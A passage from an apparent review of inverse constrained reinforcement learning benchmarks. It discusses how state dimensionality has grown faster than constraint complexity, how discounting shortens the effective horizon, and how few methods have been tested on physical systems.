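Handling many state dimensions is no longer the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues' survey compares 18 approaches, 14 of which work in continuous spaces, and Anwar and colleagues' Ant already had 113 dimensions in 2021. The complexity of the constraints has grown much less. The five rules in the robot table each limit a single quantity, and HalfCheetah's limit at −3 has been used as a test since 2021. The mazes have more interesting shapes, but their states have only four dimensions, and the forbidden regions depend on two of them.

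Real-world rules are often more complicated. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a motorway, where the right distance between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. A network could represent such a rule if the state recorded all three, but the demonstrations would have to cover their combinations. The tasks with human demonstrations come closer to this complexity, since the agents must avoid obstacles while handling objects, but every method did badly on them.

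The test episodes run for 1,000 steps, but discounting makes the effective horizon shorter. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. A shortcut that pays off only after 500 steps would add little to the agent's discounted return, so the expert's avoidance of it would give the learner little evidence of a constraint.

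The experiments with PCSE, SafeQIL and CF-KKT all ran in simulation. The physical tests were much smaller. Scobee and Sastry used walks around an obstacle, and *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* used a small robot car. The highway benchmark falls between simulation and physical testing because it combines recorded traffic with simulated experts.
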